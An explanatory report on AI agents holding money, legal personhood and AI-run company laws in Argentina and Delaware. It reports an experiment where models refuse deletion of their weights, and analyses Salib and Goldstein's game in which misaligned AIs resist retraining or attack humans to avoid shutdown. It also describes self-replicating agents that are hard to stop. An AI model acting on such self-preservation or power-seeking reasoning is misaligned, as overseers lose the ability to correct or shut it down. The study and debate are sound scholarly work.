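# AI systems as independent economic actors and as possible armed sovereigns

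## What it means for an AI to be an economic actor or a sovereign

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes part in the economy when it buys, sells or moves money. Banks and traders have long used software to do this, always on behalf of an owner who keeps the profit and is responsible for any loss. In the last few years, developers have also built AI systems that hold funds and spend them without asking anyone. Lawyers, economists and AI researchers now debate whether such a system could own property in its own right and grow rich, and whether it could one day command soldiers or weapons, or even govern. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that fund themselves, notes that legal systems do not currently recognise AI software as an independent actor.

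One such system is the Automaton, an open-source program from the Conway Research project, which the cryptocurrency outlet Bankless described in February 2026. According to Conway Research's instructions, the program first generates a cryptocurrency wallet, asks for a name, a founding instruction and its creator's address, and then starts a loop of thinking and acting. As it works, it also checks its wallet, economising when the balance runs low and stopping when it reaches zero. The program is designed to buy its own computing from Conway's cloud service without a human opening an account or approving the purchase.

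Suppose an Automaton has earned 500 dollars. Whose money is it, and who could take it away?

Anyone who has the secret key to a wallet of this kind can spend the money in it, with no identity check. The program can sign with its key, so in practice it can spend the 500 dollars, but so can anyone who copies the key, as the machine's administrator normally can. Conway's founder reports buying the servers for the cloud service himself, and a host can stop the agent, whatever its balance, by switching off the server. Qu and colleagues call this the choke point of an agent that funds itself but runs in one place. A court would not recognize the program as an owner and would presumably look for a person behind it.

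Engineers can close off some of these routes. The makers of an agent called tee_hee_he generated its wallet key and the credentials for its X account inside a sealed area of an Intel processor, which released them only after a set time. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), no developer could act as the agent during the run. This changes who can take the money but doesn't settle who owns it. Operators can also still shut down the model or the servers it runs on, so *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, lists the belief that a wallet makes an agent autonomous as a common misconception.

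The same doubt applies to the best-known rich agent, Truth Terminal, which the researcher Andy Ayrey built on an open Llama model. Someone created a cryptocurrency token in response to its posts in 2024, and its promotion of the token raised the value of its wallet above 1 million dollars, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025). Some called it the first AI millionaire. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* says it has limited autonomy to post on X, which is much less than control over its wealth.

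### Agents, instances, weights and principals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other programs. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites an ISO standard that requires only an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, which could arguably include a thermostat. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, defines those agents more strictly. They must keep assets or payment credentials over time, plan and carry out transactions themselves, do so without human approval of each one, and deal with outside systems such as exchanges. This definition excludes trading assistants that wait for a person's confirmation and bots that follow fixed rules.

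The agent runs on a trained model, which is stored as numbers called weights. When a computer loads and runs the weights, it creates an instance, or running copy, of the model. Many instances can run from the same weights at once.

The principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts and who answers for it, as an employer does for an employee. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, writes that every action of today's agents ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. The sealed wallet is an exception for keys, but the claim holds for bank accounts and legal identity. Xu would like to end this dependence by building a separate financial system for machines on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Morrison (2026), in *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals*, goes further and proposes a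 procedure by which an agent with no human or organisation behind it could register itself and receive payment when others read its record. This is one person's draft and no standards body has adopted it, but it shows that people are already designing for agents without principals.

### What counts as one AI

Ownership requires an identifiable owner, but it is hard to say where one AI ends and the next begins. In a story by Arbel and colleagues, set in 2030, a man lets his AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and work with a cluster of small, cheap agents. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the man because one of these systems had been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the assistant and its copies were one actor or eighteen.

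Several facts about software make it hard to say what counts as one AI agent. A copy may include only the weights, the weights and their standing instructions, or the entire history of a conversation. Developers also update weights, so an agent may keep its name while every part of it changes. Some instances last for minutes and others for years. Arbel and colleagues use a working definition based on goals rather than bodies or files. They count as one agent any collection of running programs that acts to bring about a reasonably coherent set of aims. This suits their purpose of finding something that a fine or a lawsuit could influence. The definition is hard to apply, though, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and nobody can yet determine goals from the weights.

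Asking an AI what it is does not settle the question either. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to. One version learned that it was its weights, another that it was a single running process, and others that they were a model family, a goal or a set of preferences. Under these definitions, deleting one set of weights destroys a self made of weights, shrinks a self made of a family of models, and leaves a self made of a goal intact as long as some other system pursues that goal.

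Before this training, the models called an identical copy "me" in fewer than 1% of answers. Afterwards, the models that had learned to identify with their weights did so in 70% of answers, and those that had learned to identify with one process never did. In test scenarios, the models that identified with their weights refused the deletion of those weights far more often than the untrained models did. Yet they approved their own shutdown 74% of the time when an identical copy would take over, compared with 47% for the untrained models. The models made these choices in written scenarios, with no money or real shutdown at stake. Still, if 1,200 short dialogues can change the answer this much, an AI's own statement about where it begins and ends is weak evidence of anything deeper.

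The problem becomes practical when an agent holds money. If it copies itself and passes on its key, both instances can spend the same 500 dollars. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. In the first, each copy has its own wallet and keeps what it earns. In the second, all copies draw on one shared wallet, and the developer who set it up can cut them off by withdrawing the funds. In the third, each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus, like a tax, into another wallet that it shares with the developer. The first arrangement looks like a population of separate owners and the second like one firm with many workers, even if the weights are identical in both. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that rent servers with bitcoin and multiply from a single node. They were tested on a replica of the Bitcoin network and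 of the server market, before any full live deployment.

### Six steps from tool to sovereign

People who argue about "AI economic actors" or "AI sovereigns" often mean different things by those terms. It helps to separate six conditions and ask what each adds.

1. Tool. A person decides on each use, and the program does what the person sets it to do. If it errs, the law treats the error as the user's own, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. The comparison comes from the legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*.

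2. Agent acting for a principal. The choice of means passes to the machine. Someone asks for a poetry reading, and the agent picks the venue and the guests. The money and the responsibility stay with the principal, who can revoke the agent's access.

3. Holder of assets in practice. The agent now has de facto control, the practical power to use or move an asset, whether or not the law recognises a right to it. The principal may be unable to get the money back, or may have lost interest and gone. Qu and colleagues divide the road to independence into four levels, and the upper three all fall within this step: the agent covers its own costs, then spreads copies faster than others can take them down, then revises its own methods as conditions change. Each level makes the agent harder to stop. None gives it any standing in court.

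4. Legal person. Legal personhood is the capacity in law to hold rights and duties in one's own name, such as owning, contracting and being sued. What changes here is the conduct of everyone else. A court will order a thief to return the money, a counterparty can enforce a contract, and a victim has someone to sue. Humans have this status by being human. Companies have it because a state grants it, and states have granted it to stranger things, including temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could extend it to AI, that none must, and that all should for now refrain.

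5. Actor with armed force. The AI can compel people who have no wish to deal with it, through weapons that it controls or through humans who fight on its orders. Weapons alone are not enough. A missile with AI guidance is armed and remains a tool, because a commander decides where it goes. Once an AI does the deciding, a court order against it is worth only as much as the force that someone can put behind the order.

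6. Sovereign. Sovereignty is supreme authority over a territory or body of people, answerable to no higher power in law. A sovereign AI would no longer need to ask for legal personhood. It would write the rules about who has it, and Chesterman wonders whether the question would then be if the machines recognise us.

An entity can have one of these attributes without the ones listed before it, so the numbering does not represent a sequence of steps. A company is a legal person without an army, and the New Zealand river is a legal person without plans. A warlord has an army but no recognition. In ancient Rome, a slave was not a legal person but could run a business with a fund that his master let him manage, the *peculium*, which some scholars now offer as a model for AI. By the nineteenth century, the English East India Company had a charter, a private army and the power to collect taxes (Singh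 and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*), but it was still a company under English law. Whether AIs are granted personhood would therefore not in itself determine whether they have money or weapons.

### Control, right and recognition

This section distinguishes what an actor can do from what it has the right to do. A car thief controls the stolen car, but the victim still owns it. This distinction helps reconcile Xu's claim that current agents cannot hold assets with the claim of Qu and colleagues that an agent can control its own wallet, since Xu is mostly describing rights and Qu and colleagues are describing control.

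How much the gap matters depends on the asset. It hardly matters for cryptocurrency, because the network transfers coins for anyone who signs with the right key. For land, shares or a bank deposit, control depends on an entry in a register that someone else keeps, so an AI has nothing to control if the registrar or bank refuses to list it. An AI without legal rights could therefore hold a lot of cryptocurrency and still be unable to buy the building that houses its servers, unless a human or a company signed for it.

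Sovereignty divides the same way, and one side of it is effective control. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by this control, as "the monopoly over the legitimate use of force", as quoted by Singh and Reuel. A monopoly means that others who use force, such as armed security guards, do so with the state's permission. Legitimate means that people broadly accept the state's claim to give orders, so it does not have to settle every dispute by force. Weber's definition of power is much less demanding. It is the probability that an actor in a relationship can carry out its will despite resistance. A gang has power in that sense on the streets where people fear it. An AI that controlled armed drones around a data centre would have it too, but would still fall well short of being a state by Weber's definition.

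A sovereign in the full sense has both control and acceptance by other states. Recognition is the act by which existing states accept another entity as a state or government, and it opens the way to treaties, embassies and a hearing as an equal. International law has its own tests for statehood, which a 1933 treaty sets out. An entity can have control or recognition without the other. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States recognized the Polish government in London while Germany occupied Poland. Many armed movements have held towns and collected taxes without having an embassy anywhere. An AI, too, might conceivably get only one of the two.

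Writers hold five views on how far along these steps AIs could or should go. The first group would give AIs rights of contract and property, and the second would have them act only through licensed companies with human owners. The third opposes both proposals and rejects legal personhood for AI altogether. The fourth thinks the legal argument may miss the danger, since AIs could gain power without any rights. The fifth, the sceptics, expect humans to remain the real actors behind the machines. These groups disagree about whether an AI can earn its upkeep, what the law already lets it hold and how wealth turns into force. They also disagree about whether armed AIs and states would bargain or fight, and whether any state would accept an AI as its equal.

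## The case for giving AIs contract and property rights

The first of the five views is that AIs should be able to make contracts and own property. The most detailed argument for it, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), presents these rights as a way to keep people safe and does not depend on whether AIs deserve them. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, think current law gives humans and capable AIs good reason to destroy each other. In their view, both sides would have a reason to hold back if AIs had the commercial rights that companies already have.

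The argument concerns misaligned AIs, meaning those that pursue at least some goals their makers or users do not want. These AIs also plan around what others are likely to do, and they have what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power. This is a wide range, above the power of GPT-4, which OpenAI could switch off at will, and below that of an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself.

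### Why both sides attack

Suppose a company owns an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement would overlap by 80%. The company will want to delete or retrain the first AI. The law allows this, and if the AI resists, the police and the courts will take the company's side. Deletion and retraining are about equally bad for the AI, because either way nobody pursues its goal any more. It therefore has a reason to resist and to disable anyone who would help the company. A limited attack would be dangerous for the AI, since if it killed one executive, it would then face everybody else. The company gets the whole benefit of shutting the AI down but shares the risk of retaliation with the rest of humanity.

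Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs, in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An AI attack is anything that would stop humans from pursuing their own goals. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
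| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, so attacking is a dominant strategy. The numbers are symmetrical, so the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

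The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order assumes that a successful attacker gains resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of those resources, that striking is better than being struck, and that a two-sided war destroys more than a one-sided one. Salib and Goldstein accept that other models are possible, including one in which each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their game therefore shows what follows if relations are that bad, and someone who doubts that they are can reasonably doubt that war is the default.

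### Why a promise not to delete AIs fails

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing left to lose. A more promising idea is to forbid deletion. Under the law that Salib and Goldstein imagine, owners would face a penalty for deleting an AI but could still make it work for them around the clock. Humans now choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying. If humans exploit and the AI obeys, the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by attacking, and humans would get only 3,000 by ignoring it, so humans exploit the AI and it obeys.

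This peace is fragile. If the prize for a one-sided attack falls from 5,000 to 3,999, the original prisoner's dilemma remains, but humans have only 3,999 to divide with an obedient AI. They must give it more than 1,000 or it will rebel. They must keep more than 3,000 or they would do better to ignore it, in which case it would attack. Those shares add up to more than 4,000, so no division works.

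The promise is also hard to believe. Whatever the AI gains comes out of the humans' share, so a more generous promise is more tempting to break. If AIs are growing stronger, humans also have a reason to break it soon, while they can still win. An AI that foresees this will disregard the promise, and both sides will face the first game again.

### How small trades change the payoffs

Buyers and sellers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Without courts, each gets 1 if neither keeps the deal and 3 if both do, but someone who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. So both cheat, or they don't trade at all. Once a court can order compensation, breaking the deal leaves each side with only 2, so both prefer to keep it and get 3.

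Humans and AIs cannot rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because the winner of a war between them would leave no court to enforce it. They can make contracts about smaller things, because the courts would still exist if either side broke the deal. For example, a human could let an AI use some computing power for its own purposes, and the AI could design a vaccine in return.

A surprise attack can win 5,000 only once, whereas trade earns each side 3 per round and can continue. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by a surprise attack. This is Salib and Goldstein's central argument. Trade creates new wealth for both sides, whereas a ban on deletion moves wealth from humans to AIs, so humans have their own reasons to keep honouring the AIs' contract and property rights.

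The result depends on discounting, the lower weight that people give to later gains. Salib and Goldstein leave it out and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is too optimistic. If each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, the expected total from trade is only 3,000, and allowing more rounds cannot raise it. To beat 5,000, the chance would have to be below 0.06%. This threshold is as artificial as the payoffs, but it shows that both sides must expect trade to last a very long time, or to grow.

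In their model, an attacker also loses everything it has earned so far. After 2,000 peaceful rounds, an AI that has earned 6,000 ends up with 5,000 if it attacks. A real attacker would presumably keep its savings and add the spoils. If so, past trade would not restrain it, and only future trade would matter.

Even with the original numbers, trade does not rule out war. If the AI expects humans to attack, attacking is still its best option, because 1,000 is better than nothing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance that humans will attack. Attacking is then worth 3,000 on average, and trading is worth half of its long-run total. Trading is better only if that total exceeds 6,000, which takes just over 2,000 rounds, compared with 1,667 if the AI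 were sure that humans would not attack.

For this reason, Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak and humans could take everything they produce. Giving something up at that stage would be credible evidence that humans intend to trade. They also cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, and that Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that commerce discourages violence, but they are weaker evidence about AIs because the people studied could not copy themselves or improve their own abilities in a few months.

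### The rights they would grant and withhold

Contracts are of little use to an AI that cannot keep what it earns, so Salib and Goldstein add the right to own property. They also add basic tort claims, which let victims sue over wrongs such as assault or damage to property. If people could smash an AI's computers with impunity, their offers to trade with it would be closer to threats. The AI would also need a fair hearing in these cases.

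In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Salib whether AIs and humans could trade without contract and property rights by relying on reputation. Salib replied that reputation works best in small groups whose members deal with each other often, and that larger economies need courts as well. He said that if the head of OpenAI emptied a cryptocurrency wallet used by GPT-6, the head would legally be taking coins he already owned. The Automaton with 500 dollars likewise controls its money in practice but has no legal remedy if someone takes it.

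Salib told Filan that the package of contract and property rights would include something like a right not to be switched off at will, and that a company could no longer direct all of an AI's time. The package would therefore be incompatible with how AIs are run now, on companies' machines and only on the companies' orders.

Salib and Goldstein would withhold three other rights. A right to self-improvement could let AIs outgrow humans quickly and upset the balance on which peace depends. A right to reproduce could let them outnumber humans, since copying an AI is far easier than raising a child. A right to privacy would hide how strong the AIs were becoming, and rivals who misjudge each other's strength are more likely to fight. Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation on political rights. Immigrants and foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts without a vote, and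 governments seldom tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless.

Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence, and require them to report how they use computing power. Because AIs could own money, courts could fine them for violations. Salib and Goldstein would base the fine on how much the violation helped the AI gain power that humans could not check, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

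### Whether human work would keep its value

Trade requires each side to have something the other wants. Humans could sell land, machines and materials, but only once. Salib and Goldstein concede that the scheme then fails unless AIs still want to buy human labour.

They think AIs might hire humans even if AIs were better at every job. Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges 300 dollars. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her 500 dollars in lost fees, so she hires Betty. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage because she gives up less by doing the job.

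Alice hires Betty because Alice's time is limited, whereas an AI can copy itself and so might have no need to hire anyone. Salib and Goldstein reply that copies need chips and electricity, so the AI would still face shortages. Whether it gains from trading with humans then depends on whether they use the resource it lacks. In their example, an AI wants only to find prime numbers, which never run out. If it is short of chips, it gains by paying people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip to find primes. If it is short of energy, it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve, because they compete with it for the energy they need to live.

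So comparative advantage can survive cheap copying, but only if the scarce resource is one that humans can do without. Even then, it doesn't keep wages above any particular level. An AI would pay a person no more than it would cost to do the job with its own chips, and that limit falls as chips become cheaper. Filan, who had not read the piece, told Salib he recalled that Matthew Barnett, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, thought wages below subsistence were very plausible. Salib agreed that nothing guarantees any particular wage and that a large surplus of workers could push pay almost to zero. He also accepted Filan's point that explaining a task to a human might cost an AI more than doing it.

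Salib's fallback is that trade does not have to last forever, as long as neither side can foresee when it will end. Filan asked whether people should then avoid trying to find out. Salib thought it was better on the whole to know, because humans could use the profitable years to steer towards a future in which trade continued. This is a more modest claim than that commerce will bring lasting peace. On this view, the rights are a way to gain time, and their value depends on how people use that time.

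### Property owners and the fear of precedent

Another argument for AI property rights would apply even if human labour were worthless. Guive Assadi, in *The Case for AI Property Rights*, and Barnett argue that AIs with property would have a stake in the legal order that protects it. If they took everything that humans own, they would set a precedent that could later be used against any of them. AIs might therefore respect the property of people who no longer did anything useful, as shareholders might oppose the seizure of a stranger's shares. So someone could expect human wages to fall to starvation level and still favour property rights for AIs, because humans would live on what they owned.

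The Portuguese Inquisition, which Salib and Goldstein cite for another purpose, offers some support for the argument that attacking one group's property makes other property less safe. The Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their assets. Lenders could not recover money from imprisoned merchants, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese at all. But the Inquisition continued, since it kept the assets and other people bore most of the cost.

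The fear of setting a precedent is also weaker when the victims are clearly distinct from everyone else. European settlers in North America took land from its inhabitants while continuing to enforce title deeds among themselves. AIs could make a similar distinction between humans and AIs, which would be easy to see.

The argument from precedent works best if there are many AIs with different goals and little trust in one another. A million copies with one shared goal would have little to fear from each other after expropriating humans. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first highly capable AI will be a single actor of this kind, and they defend their two-player model partly on that basis. If they are right, that model fits well, but the argument from precedent loses most of its force.

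### Whether rights would strengthen a rival

An AI that can earn money can also buy computing power, weapons and influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make matters worse if an AI began with moderate power, used its earnings to grow, and became so strong that it neither feared a war nor gained from trade. Humans would then have passed up a war they might have won and later lost a worse one. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, the earlier war was almost certain anyway. This reply depends on their starting premise that humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the two could have lived in peace without rights, granting rights would add a new danger while reducing the risk of war much less.

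Filan worried that trade might make AIs better at war, and that a side which expects a war has a reason to strike first. Salib told him to be "medium worried" and conceded that if both sides could predict the date of a future war, they would start it now. But he also pointed out that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources and buys its coffee instead, because even an easy war brings losses, while trade brings continuing benefits. The example shows that a large gap in strength does not make conquest inevitable. But it depends on Guatemalans producing something that Americans want, so the argument for trade with AIs still depends on what humans would have to sell.

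Filan then pointed out that developers can improve AIs faster than anyone can improve people. If both sides expect AIs to become far stronger, humans have a reason to strike before that happens, and AIs have a reason to strike before humans do. Salib answered that AIs would attack once killing humans was worth more to them than continuing to pay humans for work, which does not depend on strength alone. He argued from comparative advantage that this point could be a long way off.

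Salib and Goldstein also suggest ways to ensure that AIs would lose a lot in a war. For example, humans could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs far more than people. If an AI could still win quickly and with few losses, they write, "We are dead either way," whether or not AIs have rights. They argue that an AI would have to be very capable to do this, because it would need to win before humans could destroy the things it wanted.

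### Games with more than two players

Salib told Filan that the model's assumptions of only two players and no discounting would be false in the real world, and that he would like specialists in computational game theory to study the problem. Salib and Goldstein say early rights could be reversed, because humans would probably unite to override them if AIs did something terrible. But a law-abiding AI might then lose its property because of another AI's crime. That makes its future gains from trade less certain, and even a small yearly or daily risk of losing them can make attacking the better choice.

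If an AI keeps what it earns, companies may have little reason to pay to train it. Filan suspected that the proposal might in practice amount to a pause in AI development. Salib agreed that if Congress simply granted the rights, companies might stop building AIs of this kind or move to another country. He suggested instead that an AI could owe its maker perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had received a capped return, and compared this to OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns. He admitted that such a payment would act as a tax and prevent some trades.

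The rights would also interfere with safety work. Salib said that if an AI faces deletion or retraining for failing a test, it has a reason to resist, which makes the test dangerous in the same way as the present law. He would prefer to use the results to decide which duties an AI has, such as closer reporting. Filan said training also poses a problem, because developers improve a model gradually, and once it became capable enough to hold rights, it could object to further changes that might alter its goals. Salib said he had not thought much about this.

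Finally, a contract needs an identifiable party, which can be hard to find, as the example of the assistant with seventeen copies shows. A human who traded with an AI last year would want to know whether the AI's successor still owed any debt from the trade. Salib said he and Goldstein were considering whether company law could help, since it already gives a changing collection of people and assets a single legal identity.

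## The case for licensed companies run by AI

The second of the five views is that AI should do business only through licensed companies. An AI-run company is a registered company in which an AI system makes the ordinary decisions instead of a human manager. A state that objected to the company's conduct could fine it, seize its assets or dissolve it. The main difference from Salib and Goldstein's proposal is that the AI would have no rights against the company's owner.

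Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that software can already trade on its own and that a ban would be unlikely to stop it. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes law and regulation into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They expect AI-run businesses to move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach if they cannot operate legally in the United States. A legal form, they argue, would give courts and regulators "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

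There is some evidence for the first part of the prediction. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a small shop in San Francisco, opened in April as an experiment, where an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires staff. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied the idea, told a meeting in June that the bank Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock-trading platforms, according to Spotlight Delaware. But Morgan Stanley is an ordinary company that people can sue, so its example shows that AI is entering business, not that AI needs a new kind of company.

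### Argentina's automated company

President Javier Milei's government wants to replace Argentina's 1972 companies law. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reported on 1 June 2026 that the bill had entered the Senate. One of its new legal forms is the automated company, or *Sociedad Automatizada*. The definition quoted in elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* describes a company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other "human resources" for its ordinary operation.

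The company is liable, with its own assets, for damage its systems cause. An official close to Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, gave the example of a program that writes news articles. A newspaper could hire the program as a company, and anyone the program harmed could claim against the company's assets. The owners would have limited liability, meaning they could lose what they invested but would not owe the company's further debts.

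Accounts of the bill conflict on whether an automated company would still need a human administrator. elDiarioAR describes companies with no staff or human managers. The bill's definition fits either reading, because it dispenses with people only for "ordinary operation", so a human director could still approve the accounts and deal with the courts. The difference matters to anyone the company harms, because a court can hold a careless director personally liable but not an algorithm.

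The government's main aim is to attract business. Sturzenegger compares the plan with Ireland's use of favourable tax and legal rules to draw companies rich in intellectual property. The same bill would let companies state their purpose in general terms, register with electronic signatures and settle internal disputes under foreign law. These changes would make it easier to found a company, but a vague purpose would also make it harder for a regulator to show that an AI has acted outside it.

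FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026), a joint statement by Argentine civil society groups, objects that the reform obscures who really owns a company. If so, a victim could use the register to find the company but not the person behind it. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies, but its summary includes identifying real owners and its title refers to human responsibility.

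The government's bill was in committee in August 2026, and the press had reported no floor vote by the end of November. Some of the resistance has little to do with AI. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the provincial senate of Corrientes expresses concern about how the new law would affect provincial powers.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware matters because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) described plans for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies may be excused from some rules. A draft bill followed on 2 June 2026. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which carries the heading of the Delaware House of Representatives, would create the Artificial Intelligence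 Company, or AIC.

Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. The company could make contracts, hold property and be sued in its own name. Under the draft, only the member may bring a case to enforce the company's rights, so the AI could not go to court on its own initiative. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez nevertheless write that the company could sue "at the agent's direction".

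The member could retrain the AI, take out profits or dissolve the company at any time. If the member died or went bankrupt, the AIC would have no member and would have to close. One AIC could not own another. These rules would prevent an AI from using this type of company to own itself or outlive its owner.

However, they do not guarantee a human owner. Only organisations can apply to the sandbox, so the member would always be another Delaware entity, such as a limited liability company. The member would have to name an individual as a contact, but that individual would not necessarily have any obligations. There could be several companies between the member and the person who ultimately profits.

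In return for limited liability, the member would have to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The company would need enough capital for its line of business and enough money to pay its debts as they fell due. Its assets would have to exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount, and it would have to hold at least that much in cash or near-cash assets. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, for which the draft gives no figure. If the company fell short, the member would have to add money, and a creditor could go to court to make the member do so.

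The AI manager would have to document every action in a signed record. Suing a machine for wrongs such as fraud is difficult because they depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. The draft would therefore have courts presume that the AI knew any fact it held or could derive from its training, and that it intended whatever consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

AICs would exist only inside the sandbox, which would last 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test. A committee of ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice or their delegates, would decide who got in. The draft rules out only banking by name. Its definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals so, read literally, it also limits tests to customers and suppliers that are organisations. An AIC would have to tell counterparties that the state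 did not endorse it, when its test would end and where they could complain.

Each applicant would swear that it was technically able to shut its AI down. The Secretary of State could suspend a test at once, and order the company dissolved, for any activity outside the AIC's approved purpose or on reasonable grounds to believe that the member had broken the law or was about to. The member could appeal to the committee but no further.

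According to Quinn, no legislator had introduced the draft by 19 November 2026, and the legislature does not return until January 2027. To pass, the bill would need the support of three-fifths of each house because it would tax each AIC $1,000 a year.

### The A-corp and the problem of finding the right AI

The Argentine and Delaware schemes would both identify the company that caused a harm, but they would do little to identify which AI inside it made the decision. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel and colleagues, addresses this with a third design, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Arbel and colleagues want it to provide two kinds of identity, which they call thin and thick.

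Thin identity connects each act of an AI to a responsible human. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are, so that investigators can trace a payment to a person. Every A-corp would have a digital certificate. The company's human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other AIs, such as letting a purchasing agent spend up to 200 dollars a day. Anything done with the certificate could be traced to the owner, and a contract or payment made without it would not legally be the A-corp's act.

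This works better for harm done through transactions than for other kinds of harm. In Arbel and colleagues' story of the home internet connection, the AIs got into a defence contractor's network by entering default passwords, which requires no certificate. An AI trying to avoid blame would leave its illegal acts unsigned, and investigators would have to trace it some other way, perhaps through whoever paid for its computing. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they discuss making them compulsory. That would help with unsigned acts only if the companies that rent out computers enforced the rule.

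Thick identity picks out a lasting decision-maker with reasonably stable goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs it because AIs make many decisions that no human reviews, so a penalty for the owner may come too late or be poorly targeted. A penalty for the AI itself could work better, but only if it falls on the AI that misbehaved, since otherwise that AI has no reason to change.

Establishing thick identity doesn't require looking inside the models. Whatever an AI wants, it needs money, energy and above all computing power, and it would hold these through an A-corp. A manager that gave the certificate to an AI with different goals could lose everything to it, so the manager would grant broad powers only to AIs that shared its goals and would audit the rest. A-corps that did this badly would be robbed or run out of money, and those that survived would each behave like one agent with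 one set of goals. Such an agent would have a reason to obey the law even if it didn't care about it, because damages would come out of the resources it needed.

The second half of this argument depends on competition over a long period. Competition removes bad A-corps only after they fail, and some could do serious harm first. It also rewards whatever makes money and keeps it, so it favours lawful A-corps only if courts catch the unlawful ones often enough and an A-corp has enough to lose.

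### Who pays for 1 million dollars of harm

Suppose an AI-run company maintains computer systems for small firms. It has $100,000 in capital and no insurance. Its AI manager deletes the firms' databases by mistake, causing $1 million in damage. Nobody has committed fraud, and the work was within the company's purpose.

In Argentina, the automated company would pay out its 100,000 dollars and the firms would bear the other 900,000. They could sue someone else, such as the AI's developer, but would have to show that that party was at fault or otherwise legally responsible.

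In Delaware, the answer depends on which part of the draft a court gives priority. Assume that the minimum capital is also $100,000. After the accident, the company has $100,000 in assets and owes $1 million, so it would need more than $1.1 million in assets to be adequately capitalized again. Taken literally, the duty to add capital would require the member to contribute just over $1 million. The firms could enforce that duty and recover everything, and the member would bear the whole loss.

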